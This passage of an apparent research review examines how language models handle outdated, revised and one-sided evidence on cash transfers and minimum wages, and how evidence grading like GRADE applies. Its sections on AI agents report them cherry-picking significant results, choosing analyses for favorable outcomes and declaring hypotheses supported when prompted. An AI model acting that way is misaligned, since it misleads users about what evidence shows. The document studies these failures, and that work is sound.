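| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that the eight models "fare better on older medical knowledge," but on the 512 changed verdicts only six did. Llama and OLMo scored better against the latest verdicts.

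The scores are also close to what guessing would produce. A program that chose among the three verdicts at random would score about 33 against either set. With 512 questions, gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so models that give definite verdicts more often will tend to look more up to date than cautious ones.

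Two other results are more persuasive. Average scores on the full set of questions were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training cutoffs were in 2023, so they can't explain the difference, though newer questions may be harder. When explaining their answers, the models also often cited specific reviews and meta-analyses that were at least ten years old.

OLMo's result complicates the explanation based on repetition. The researchers searched only OLMo's training text and found more mentions of older reviews, yet OLMo did better on the latest verdicts. Repetition probably contributes to stale answers, but this test doesn't show how much.

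### What newer models do with old and new documents

Developers released all eight of those models by January 2025, and newer models answer questions about recent changes more accurately. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies. When given no documents, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% of the questions about recent medical reversals correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 got between 92% and 100% right, depending on the set of questions.

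Ahmed and colleagues then gave models an authentic but outdated document and counted how often a right answer became wrong. When the document had only a neutral label, 30% of a Llama model's right answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document over any conflicting prior knowledge. Those higher rates are partly due to the bad instruction, so the neutral condition is closer to an ordinary search. In a separate stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

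The researchers also tested whether models use dates. For 50 reversals, they kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so the document was valid on one date and outdated on the other. Changing the date made little difference. But if the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47.

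Even with the right document, a model may not give a fully current answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, providing each earlier recommendation along with evidence from the guideline that had revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes and gave medically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%.

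Most of the failures were probably omissions, such as leaving out a condition on which patients qualify. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, fully incorporated 58.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. The outdated share was 10.7% when the revision changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, and 3.0% when it added a new recommendation. A revision from 2.0 points to 4.1 resembles the first kind because it changes only the strength of the finding, not the direction. The result is worrying because policy findings often change this way, though nobody has tested whether it carries over from medicine to policy.

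A test of a model's knowledge can go out of date, as when cancer guidelines change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,992 cases for testing whether a model can classify how advanced a cancer is under current guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 got 65% to 67% right. Some of their mistakes may come from outdated guidelines and others from the difficulty of the cases, but the overall scores don't separate the two.

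The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on current guidelines. Its accuracy on questions about the most common type of lung cancer rose from 45% to 58% on their test but fell from 33% to 23% on an older test, whose answer key largely follows outdated advice. A developer who had only the older test would conclude that the update had made the model worse.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so today's leading models may well do better.

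### Deleting the old claim

Developers could try to remove an outdated claim from a model by further training, a process called unlearning. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this on claims from three groups of papers, including 91 that journals later retracted. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both.

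One common method lowered OLMo's accuracy on the retracted claims from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on differently worded ones. The method had mostly changed OLMo's answers to particular questions without removing the claims. Another method worked much better on Llama, lowering its accuracy on the differently worded questions from 76% to 13%. But Llama's score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 65% to 51%.

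For most policy research, a model should retain both the old and new estimates and which came later, even if the old one could be deleted perfectly. A model without a record of the 2.0-point estimate couldn't recognize that a blog post quoting it was describing an early draft.

### Checking whether a source is current

A second model can check an answer before the user sees it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models as checkers on 48 cases where one internet standard had replaced another. The checkers saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the dates and abstracts of both documents. When they also had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, each caught at least 47 of the 48 errors.

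Real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements from the record. In the 24 affected cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 errors with the documents alone but only one when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. When the researchers warned the models that the record was incomplete, the counts rose to 22, 23 and 17, respectively. False alarms also returned, with GPT-5.5 wrongly flagging eight of 48 older standards that were still in force, up from none with the record and no warning.

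Economists' catalogues are incomplete records in the same sense. A checker that trusted the EconPapers page would approve an answer giving the $2,000 figure.

A checker without a good record of which documents have been replaced may rely on similar titles. When the models had only the documents, every standard they wrongly flagged as replaced had nearly the same title as a newer one. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* reports on the American trial, and *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* is a 2025 paper on Barcelona. A model could easily mistake the second for an update of the first, although they describe different experiments.

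### What to put in the answer

Searching by default should correct many answers about changes after the training cutoff. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. But a search for the OpenResearch trial can return the old abstract from the study's website. Ranking newer documents higher reduced overturned answers by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. For a number from a working paper, the model should open the latest version of the paper itself, which for the OpenResearch trial is marked "Revised January 2026" on the cover.

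Dates seem to have little effect on which documents a model chooses, but they help the person reading the answer. "A 2024 study found" is too vague for a paper with four sets of numbers. It would be better to write: "In the January 2026 version of the working paper, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, not counting the payments; earlier versions gave $1,500 and $2,000." A short answer could drop the last clause, but it should keep the version date.

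The model can also mention what might have changed since its training. A specific warning, such as that the paper has not been peer reviewed and its estimate has been revised several times, is more useful than "research is always evolving," which applies to every answer. A model without access to search should add that there may be a newer version of the paper than the one in its training data.

These remedies work best when a new source clearly replaces an old one, as with a court ruling or a revised paper. That rarely happens across a whole field of research. No single date marks when "cash doesn't make people work less" stopped being a fair summary, and for many programs in poorer countries it still is. A model therefore has to say which people and programs the evidence covers.

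## How models change their conclusions when shown new or one-sided evidence

Suppose a user pastes the January 2026 paper on the OpenResearch trial into a chat and asks again whether cash payments make people work less. The model now has the current numbers, so it is less likely to give an outdated answer. But it still has to combine the study with what it learned from earlier research, and it could give the new study too much or too little weight.

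Another user might paste in a think tank's summary of four studies that all point the same way. The model should then allow for the studies the summary leaves out.

### Bayes' rule and the weight of earlier evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much new evidence should change a belief. The first section used it to average estimates. For two competing claims, it has a simpler form that uses odds:

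posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. In an invented example, a model gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, to the older claim that a cash program has little effect on work. A new study then finds a result that would be three times as likely if the program reduced work substantially. The likelihood ratio for the "little effect" claim is 1/3, so its odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, which still makes it the more likely claim.

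Language models seem to keep less of their earlier view than this. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. They measured how probable a model found each possible answer to a problem, then showed it an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator, and measured again. They describe the change with a modified rule:

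posterior odds = (prior odds)^*w* × evidence factor

Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models for which they report it, and every value they measured in other subjects was also below 1. In the cash example, with the evidence factor fixed at the correct 1/3, the model would end up here:

| Weight on the prior (*w*) | Odds of "little effect" after the new study | Probability |
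|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.65 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1 | 34% |

At a weight of 0.4, the model would tell the user that the new study had probably overturned the older view, even though it had judged the study's strength correctly. It would also become too doubtful of a firmly established finding. If it had started at odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the finding, it should end at 97% confidence, but it would end at 68%.

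The modified rule can also make a model less sure of its conclusion after a study that agrees with the earlier evidence. If the new result were three times as likely under the "little effect" claim, the model's confidence in that claim should rise from 90% to 96%. With a weight of 0.4, it would fall to 88%.

All of this is an extrapolation from calculations with one right answer. The evidence factor could also be too high or too low, which might offset the effect of a low weight on the prior or make it worse. But the general pattern fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that a single page from an outdated document was often enough to overturn a correct answer.

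Kawada and Kellis also report that models accept a wrong answer more readily if they were already likely to give it. In their example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If the model was likely to make that mistake anyway, the calculator's output reinforces it. Similarly, a model that learned the outdated 2.0-point figure from the first OpenResearch abstract would probably accept it from an old web page more readily than it would accept a random wrong number.

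Models also fail to apply their own judgments. In a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem. So a chatbot that correctly lists a study's flaws when asked may still ignore them when it summarizes the study.

### Overreaction and entrenchment

One way to stop a model from dropping its prior is to combine the prior with the new evidence outside the model. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising patterns in datasets. The system asks a model many times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks the same number of times after showing it the results of an analysis. It counts the "true" answers from both rounds and adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to represent knowing nothing at the start.

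Suppose a model answers "true" 30 times out of 30 before it sees a study's results. After seeing that the results are evenly balanced, it answers "true" 15 times out of 30. The later answers alone give a probability of 50%, which ignores the model's earlier view. The explicit update counts both sets of answers and gives (1 + 30 + 15) ÷ (2 + 60), or 74%.

Balanced evidence shouldn't change a belief much, so 74% is closer to what Bayes' rule would give. But the method gives the 30 earlier answers as much weight as the 30 later ones, whether the prior comes from one study or a hundred. It also counts the prior twice if the later answers already take it into account.

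The best evidence on how models respond to a stream of real data comes from biochemistry. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose which experiments to run in batches, for example which protein variants or reaction conditions to test. The models received the results of each batch before choosing the next. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated the probability each model assigned to each option being the best.

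The test for overreaction relies on the principle that a rational person's current belief should not predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should already have raised it today. If high estimates tend to come down later and low ones tend to go up, the earlier results moved them too far. If estimates keep moving in the same direction, the person was too slow to give up the old view, which researchers call entrenchment.

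All five models overreacted. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of evidence, which seems to have replaced most of their initial beliefs. It made little difference whether the prompt named the chemicals or removed all the chemistry. Akke and colleagues corrected for noise in their measurements, which would otherwise make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact.

Earlier work had found entrenchment in other tasks. When models reasoned in several steps to forecast real events or review academic papers, their beliefs drifted back toward where they began. Akke and colleagues point out that those models had plenty of background knowledge and received no new data. A policy question that comes with a new trial looks more like the biochemistry case.

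The puzzles by Zeevi and colleagues, described earlier, fit that explanation less well. Claude Opus 5 had all the laboratory reports in its prompt and still usually chose the answer a biologist would expect. The difference may be that the biochemistry models received clear numerical results, while the puzzle required a model to work out how 24 reports fitted together. If so, a chatbot could overreact to the single clear number in a new trial's abstract and make poor use of an older literature that it has to piece together from many pages.

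### Reasoning, code and larger models

Some of these failures are probably arithmetic errors, which better tools can fix. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins and fixed the probability of each experimental result for each class. They gave a model a prior and a series of results, then asked it for the probability of every class. Because they had set all the numbers, they could calculate the correct answer.

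Models that answered without a reasoning stage generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version of the task and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In the harder version, which has no exact formula, models that could write and run code came close to the right answer.

This is encouraging, but a user who pastes in the OpenResearch paper doesn't supply the likelihood ratio. Someone has to judge how probable a 4.1-point fall in employment in Texas and Illinois would be if cash usually had no effect, allowing for chance, bias and differences between places. A model can judge this badly even if it then uses a code tool to do the multiplication correctly.

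Larger models also update more coherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on everyday inferences. For example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers," which should raise the odds that their favorite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. The researchers compared each change in a model's odds with the change implied by its own likelihoods. The correlation between the two rose closely with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

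Every model still changed its odds by less than Bayes' rule required. The change was 39% of the required size in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 48% in one with 15 billion. None of the models was larger, and none had gone through post-training, so these results may not apply to today's chatbots. An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found no improvement with size.

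Models may change their odds too little and also overreact, since the two findings come from different measurements and very different tasks. Imran and colleagues measured how strongly a model responds to evidence, while Kawada and Kellis measured how much of its prior survives. A model could give too little weight to both the new evidence and its prior, which would leave it less certain than either the old studies or the new one justified.

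None of these experiments had a model combine a new study with existing research on a policy. They give good reason to expect mistakes but little basis for predicting the direction of a mistake on a particular question. A user could check how a study changes the model's estimate by asking for the estimate before pasting in the study and again afterwards.

### Counting one source several times

A chatbot that retrieves Dube and Zipperer's minimum-wage database, Dube and Lindner's survey and the Economic Policy Institute's FAQ has more than one independent source, because the three aren't copies of one another, but fewer than three, for the reasons given in the section on consensus.

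Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much such reports should count in a simple case. A hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each produce three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source from 0, where the reports' errors are unrelated, to 1, where the reports are always right or wrong together.

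A single report at 65% multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. If three reports from one source agree and the fact was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the correct probability is:

| Correlation between reports from one source | What three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
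| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Developers often tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 2,976 of these small worlds. They told the models how strongly the reports depended on one another, so the models could answer well without the instruction.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly. When the reports were independent, this raised their typical error from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 worlds, but its answers improved because they had been poor without it. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

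So "count each source once" is a good rule for five newspaper articles about one press release, but it discards information when a group of economists has written several papers with partly different data. A stronger model would do better with a description of how the sources overlap, such as which ones share authors or datasets, or study the same minimum-wage increases. That is harder in practice than in these worlds, where the researchers supplied the exact correlation, because nobody knows the equivalent number for the minimum-wage literature.

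### Three hundred agents and the minimum wage

The most relevant test of one-sided evidence used the minimum wage itself. In *Claude Code 45*, Cunningham (2026) describes an experiment with 300 AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code and use the results to choose their next step. Each agent had to estimate the effect of the minimum wage on employment from the same data, which combined employment statistics for each state and year with a record of minimum wages.

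Every agent also read a summary of a methods guide that Cunningham had written with other economists. A third of the agents read nothing further. Another third also read a short summary of the literature that pointed to job losses and listed four papers in support. The rest read an equally long summary that pointed to no effect, also with four papers in support. Both summaries described real research, so the experiment tests selective citation, not false information.

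Cunningham required all 150 agents in the first wave to use one modern method, which compares states that raised their minimum wage only with states that had not yet raised theirs or never did. The agents could still choose the outcome and the years, and nearly all of them (97%) chose teenage employment as the outcome.

The three groups' estimates had almost the same distribution. The average was a little lower among agents who had read about job losses, mainly because more of them studied the years after 2009, when states made larger increases. None of these differences was statistically detectable.

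Cunningham asked the agents to explain their results and had GPT-4o mini score each explanation from −1 (confident that the effect was negative) to +1 (confident that it was positive). Agents that had read about job losses expressed more confidence that the minimum wage reduces employment, although their results were about the same as the other agents'.

A second wave of 150 agents could choose their method. The options now included two-way fixed effects, an older kind of regression that the methods guide had warned about. Agents that had read about job losses chose it about 24 percentage points more often than the others. On average they also found larger job losses than before, while the other two groups' results barely changed.

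The obvious suspect is the flaw that the guide had warned about, which is that the older method can use states that have already raised their minimum as a comparison group. But when Cunningham applied the old and new methods to the same years, the estimates were nearly the same. Two other choices, both of which the older method allows, seem to have moved the result:

- The agents studied longer periods, 21.6 years on average compared with 17.1 in the first wave. The modern method can't span an increase in the federal minimum, because that can leave no unaffected states to compare. The older method runs anyway.
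- They used the level of the minimum wage in place of a simple yes or no for whether a state had raised it. More than two-thirds of the agents that had read about job losses did this, and none of the others did.

In the first wave, only 3 of 49 estimates in the job-loss group were statistically significant (Cunningham left out one extreme value). Almost half of the estimates were significant among the agents in that group that switched to the older method.

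These choices changed what was being estimated. The modern method estimates the average effect of raising the minimum wage at all, in the states and years the agent picked. The regression on the wage level estimates something closer to an effect per dollar, over a longer period, with weights that are hard to interpret and can be negative. An agent that reports larger losses from the regression has answered a different question, so it hasn't contradicted the first-wave result. Someone who read only its report wouldn't know that a list of four papers had influenced which question it answered.

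Cunningham doesn't know why the job-loss summary had this effect. The papers in both summaries used the older method, which makes it less likely that the agents were copying the methods they read about. It is also unclear why the no-effect summary changed so little. Perhaps it contained nothing new to the agents, since a model trained on the recent literature may already favor small effects.

The tone scores also call for caution. GPT-4o mini may have scored an explanation as more negative partly because it discussed papers about job losses, even if the agent was no more certain of its own result. The details come from a newsletter post. Cunningham's *Working papers, works in progress and other writings* lists the full paper as pre-registered and under revision for the journal *Economic Inquiry*.

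### Does a stated opinion change the estimates?

Other researchers have given agents an opinion instead of a reading list, and their results conflict. The best comparison is between two teams that used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Dozens of human research teams had already studied that question and reached widely varying results.

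Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a paragraph stating either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief, and told all of them to rigorously analyze data on immigration and welfare attitudes. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then picked one of the hundred to report. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with welfare attitudes, the groups' estimates still differed by 0.008.

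Because the agents kept a record of every analysis, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and moved further apart with the final choice. One pair of agents found essentially the same negative relationship in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls.

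For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. An anti-immigration opinion in the prompt changed the methods the agents used, but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

Directly telling the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A careful analyst decides beforehand what would count as support, for example that four of six estimates must be negative and statistically significant. Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule when given this instruction.

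| Experiment | What the agents read | Did the estimates move? | Did the conclusions move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, fixed method | Four papers finding job losses | Hardly | Yes, they were more confident |
| Cunningham, free choice | Four papers finding job losses | Yes | Yes |
| Miao and colleagues | A stated belief | Yes | Yes |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A stated opinion | No | No |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A request for supporting results | No | Yes, for Claude Code |

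Some of the disagreement over stated opinions may come from what the researchers counted. Miao and colleagues made each agent choose a single result, which gives an opinion one more chance to affect the outcome, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates the agents produced. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in Miao and colleagues' study appeared before the agents chose. The teams also used different models and prompts. With about 20 runs in each condition, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

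A larger experiment produced results between those two. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three other datasets and specified in advance exactly what the agents should estimate. Telling an agent to seek confirmation changed its conclusions far more than telling it that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible, which had only a modest effect. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that openly encouraged a search for favorable results than with the most skeptical prompt. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, also found that subtle framing could push agents to search for confirming results.

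Across these experiments, asking a model for a particular conclusion appears to be the most reliable way to get it. An opinion alone has a smaller and less certain effect. Cunningham's two waves suggest that freedom to choose the method also matters, though Miao and colleagues still saw a gap when they fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate.

### Searching without an opinion

An agent can produce a misleading result even if nobody tells it what to find. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) invented data for a job-support program that had no effect and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time, whereas an analysis chosen in advance would produce one 5% of the time.

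An agent can present a chance result as a finding without being dishonest. The imaginary trial measured nine outcomes at two dates. If those 18 results were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets, and an agent that reported the most striking one would appear to have discovered something.

The researchers then gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling result. Because an agent can be run many times, they could test whether it chose its analysis because of the result it gave. They repeated the task on random parts of the data, some of which made the original analysis look strong and others weak. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the result looked favorable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis regardless of how the result looked.

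That ratio can also be used to correct a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the policy had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If an agent is twice as likely to report an analysis when it looks favorable, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant.

Claude models may not be safe from this. Opus 5.5 found a significant result in more than half of the datasets with no effects. The New Jersey study is also so well known that a model might choose the standard analysis from memory. An agent's claim that it showed restraint is weak evidence that it did. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its original analysis when the result was significant.

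### What this means for a chatbot that only summarizes

Most people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage don't give it data to analyze. Without data, the chatbot can't lengthen the period or swap one regression for another, so the largest shifts in Cunningham's second wave have no direct equivalent in these conversations. But it does choose which studies to mention, which of their results to quote and how confidently to describe them.

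Those choices changed even though the estimates stayed the same. Agents in Cunningham's first wave wrote more confidently about job losses after reading about four papers, even when their own results were contrary or inconclusive. A chatbot summarizing research has no results of its own to compare with the papers. A user who pastes in an advocacy group's list of studies and asks what the research shows is roughly repeating Cunningham's experiment without the data. The answer will probably lean toward the list, though none of these researchers tested a chatbot on that task.

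The wording of a question can influence a model's conclusion as an instruction would. "Find me studies showing that the minimum wage kills jobs" is a legitimate request, and a model can answer it by listing such studies. The mistake is to then say that the research supports the claim, as Claude Code did in the immigration experiment. A model can avoid this by deciding what would count as support before it reads the results, and by saying that it searched for only one side.

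Checking a finished answer is unlikely to catch the bias. In the study by Miao and colleagues, another AI model reviewed the agents' reports for serious errors of method and passed 86% of them. Human reviewers with statistical training looked at 40 of the reports, and 78% of those were passed by a majority of the reviewers. Most of the analyses were defensible individually. The bias was revealed by the pattern across many agents, which someone reading a single report can't see.

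Reviewers have more evidence for judging an analysis when they can see how the agent produced it. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor the full record of each run, and it rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to seek confirmation, compared with 23% of those from agents given neutral instructions. The auditor checked for invented results and invalid methods, so it could still pass a sound analysis that an agent had picked for its conclusion. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to this record is a list of the studies it found, including the ones it left out of the answer.

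## Stating how strong the evidence is without false balance

A model can find the right studies, weigh them sensibly and still tell the user very little by writing "the evidence is uncertain." That phrase can mean at least four different things:

| What is uncertain | A sentence a model could write |
|---|---|
| The estimate has a wide interval | "In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month lowered employment by about 4 percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly be as small as 1 point or as large as 7." |
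| The study design is weak | "Employment rose by 4.8% when Brazil expanded its cash program, but nobody assigned families by lot, so something else may have caused part of the rise." |
| The effect varies between settings | "Cash tends to increase work in poorer countries, but it reduced work in Texas and Illinois, so the answer depends on who gets the money." |
| Experts disagree | "Economists who study the same minimum wage increases still disagree about whether they cost jobs, partly because they compare different states." |

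Writing "the evidence on employment is mixed, and more research is needed" wouldn't be false in any of the four cases, but it wouldn't be much use to a city official planning a cash program. In the first case, a larger trial would narrow the interval. In the second, more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is how families got into the program. In the third, the official should look for studies of people like the city's own residents, because the effect varies from place to place. In the fourth, it would help to know what the economists disagree about, because their disagreement may not affect the decision.

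### How medicine grades evidence

The most widely used system for rating evidence is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Cochrane, whose medical reviews appeared in the section on stale answers, has adopted it, according to Schünemann and Higgins. It works like this:

1. Reviewers choose one outcome, such as deaths or employment, and rate all the evidence on that outcome together. The same trials can get a high grade for one outcome and a low grade for another.
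2. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high." Evidence from other studies starts at "low."
3. The grade drops by one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds: bias in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained differences between results, evidence about the wrong people or policy (which GRADE calls indirectness), imprecise estimates, and publication bias.
4. The grade can rise, mainly for studies without random assignment, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

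The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* defines the four possible grades by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. Santesso and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, suggest standard wording for each, which a language model could easily adopt:

| Grade | What it means | Wording for a policy that appears to reduce work |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces work" |
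| Moderate | It is probably close but could be substantially different | "probably reduces work" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "may reduce work" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

An effect can be large, and worth acting on, even when the evidence for it gets a low grade. The handbook's example is giving antibiotics quickly to patients with severe infections. No randomized trial has compared this with waiting, so the evidence is weak, but doctors strongly recommend it because the likely benefits clearly outweigh the harms. A model that reports "low-certainty evidence" for a policy should therefore not imply that the policy doesn't work.

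### GRADE and the large trial that disagrees

The GRADE handbook sensibly warns about small trials even before a large one is available. It describes a review of eight trials of preventive antibiotics for patients with weakened immune systems. Together the trials suggested that the drugs cut deaths from infection by 62%, with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. But they covered only 1,022 patients and 69 deaths, while a single trial designed to detect a more realistic effect would have needed about 6,400 patients. Reviewers would consider lowering the grade of the evidence for that reason alone. The handbook also lists treatments, such as magnesium for preventing deaths after heart attacks, that looked effective in small trials until larger ones refuted the results.

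When results conflict, reviewers first look at how far apart the estimates are and how much their confidence intervals overlap. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented sets of four trials to show why the average isn't enough. In the first set, a treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 24% to 29% in every trial. In the second, it cuts the risk by more than half in two trials and raises it by about a fifth in the other two. The pooled result is a cut of 26% or 27% in both sets, with almost the same confidence interval, so a language model that quoted only the pooled number would describe them almost identically.

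Whether differences between studies matter depends on the question. In a review of pain relief after knee surgery, 12 of 13 trials favored the treatment, so there was little conflict about whether it helped. But five of the 13 found a benefit smaller than 10 points on a 100-point scale, the least that the reviewers considered worthwhile, so the results did conflict on whether patients would get a worthwhile benefit.

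Finally, reviewers ask whether some difference between the patients or treatments explains the conflict. Guyatt and colleagues are skeptical of such explanations unless reviewers named them in advance, predicted their direction and tested few of them. An explanation is also more believable if it comes from comparing groups within one trial than if it comes from comparing different trials. The comparison of the two benefit rules in Barcelona was made within one trial.

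Nobody appears to have published a GRADE rating for the American cash pilots. The table gives one plausible set of judgments about their effect on employment, first for all thirty randomized pilots and then for the OpenResearch trial alone.

| Reason to lower the grade | All thirty pilots | OpenResearch trial alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes. Attrition averaged 37% | No. Attrition was 4% |
| Unexplained differences | Yes. Effects ran from −19 to +20 points | Not applicable to one trial |
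| Indirectness | Perhaps. All ran during or soon after the pandemic | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Imprecision | Yes. Even the sign of the average is unclear | Yes. The fall could be 1 point or 7 |
| Publication bias | Perhaps. Many pilots have no published results | Unlikely |
| Resulting grade | Very low | Moderate |

A reviewer could raise the grade from "very low" to "moderate" by leaving out 29 studies. Under GRADE, reviewers don't lower the grade for inconsistency when there is only one study, because there are no other results to compare it with. The handbook allows reviewers to concentrate on the soundest studies if differences in quality explain the conflict, and that would be reasonable here. But if a model writes "moderate-certainty evidence" without naming the studies behind the grade, readers can't see that the most important judgment was which studies to include.

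GRADE is harder to use for minimum wages. With no randomized trials, even 97 careful studies start at "low," and the effects they find are too small to raise the grade. That grade is defensible because economists disagree about which places to compare, but it is nearly useless for telling a good minimum-wage study from a bad one. The GRADE Working Group sees the system's main merit as making reviewers state their judgments openly, and doesn't promise that two reviewers will reach the same grade. So the reasons for a grade are usually more useful to a chatbot's user than the grade itself.

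### The climate panel's two scales

GRADE doesn't treat expert opinion as a kind of evidence, so it has no direct way to report that experts disagree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a way to do this. Since 2010, it has asked its authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together, these ratings give a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high."

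A second scale uses ordinary words to express the probability that something is true. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. This scale is normally used only when there is enough confidence in the finding to estimate a probability.

The panel used both scales in its 2021 report to describe how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It judged that the warming would "very likely" be between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, a difference that a single scale couldn't have expressed.

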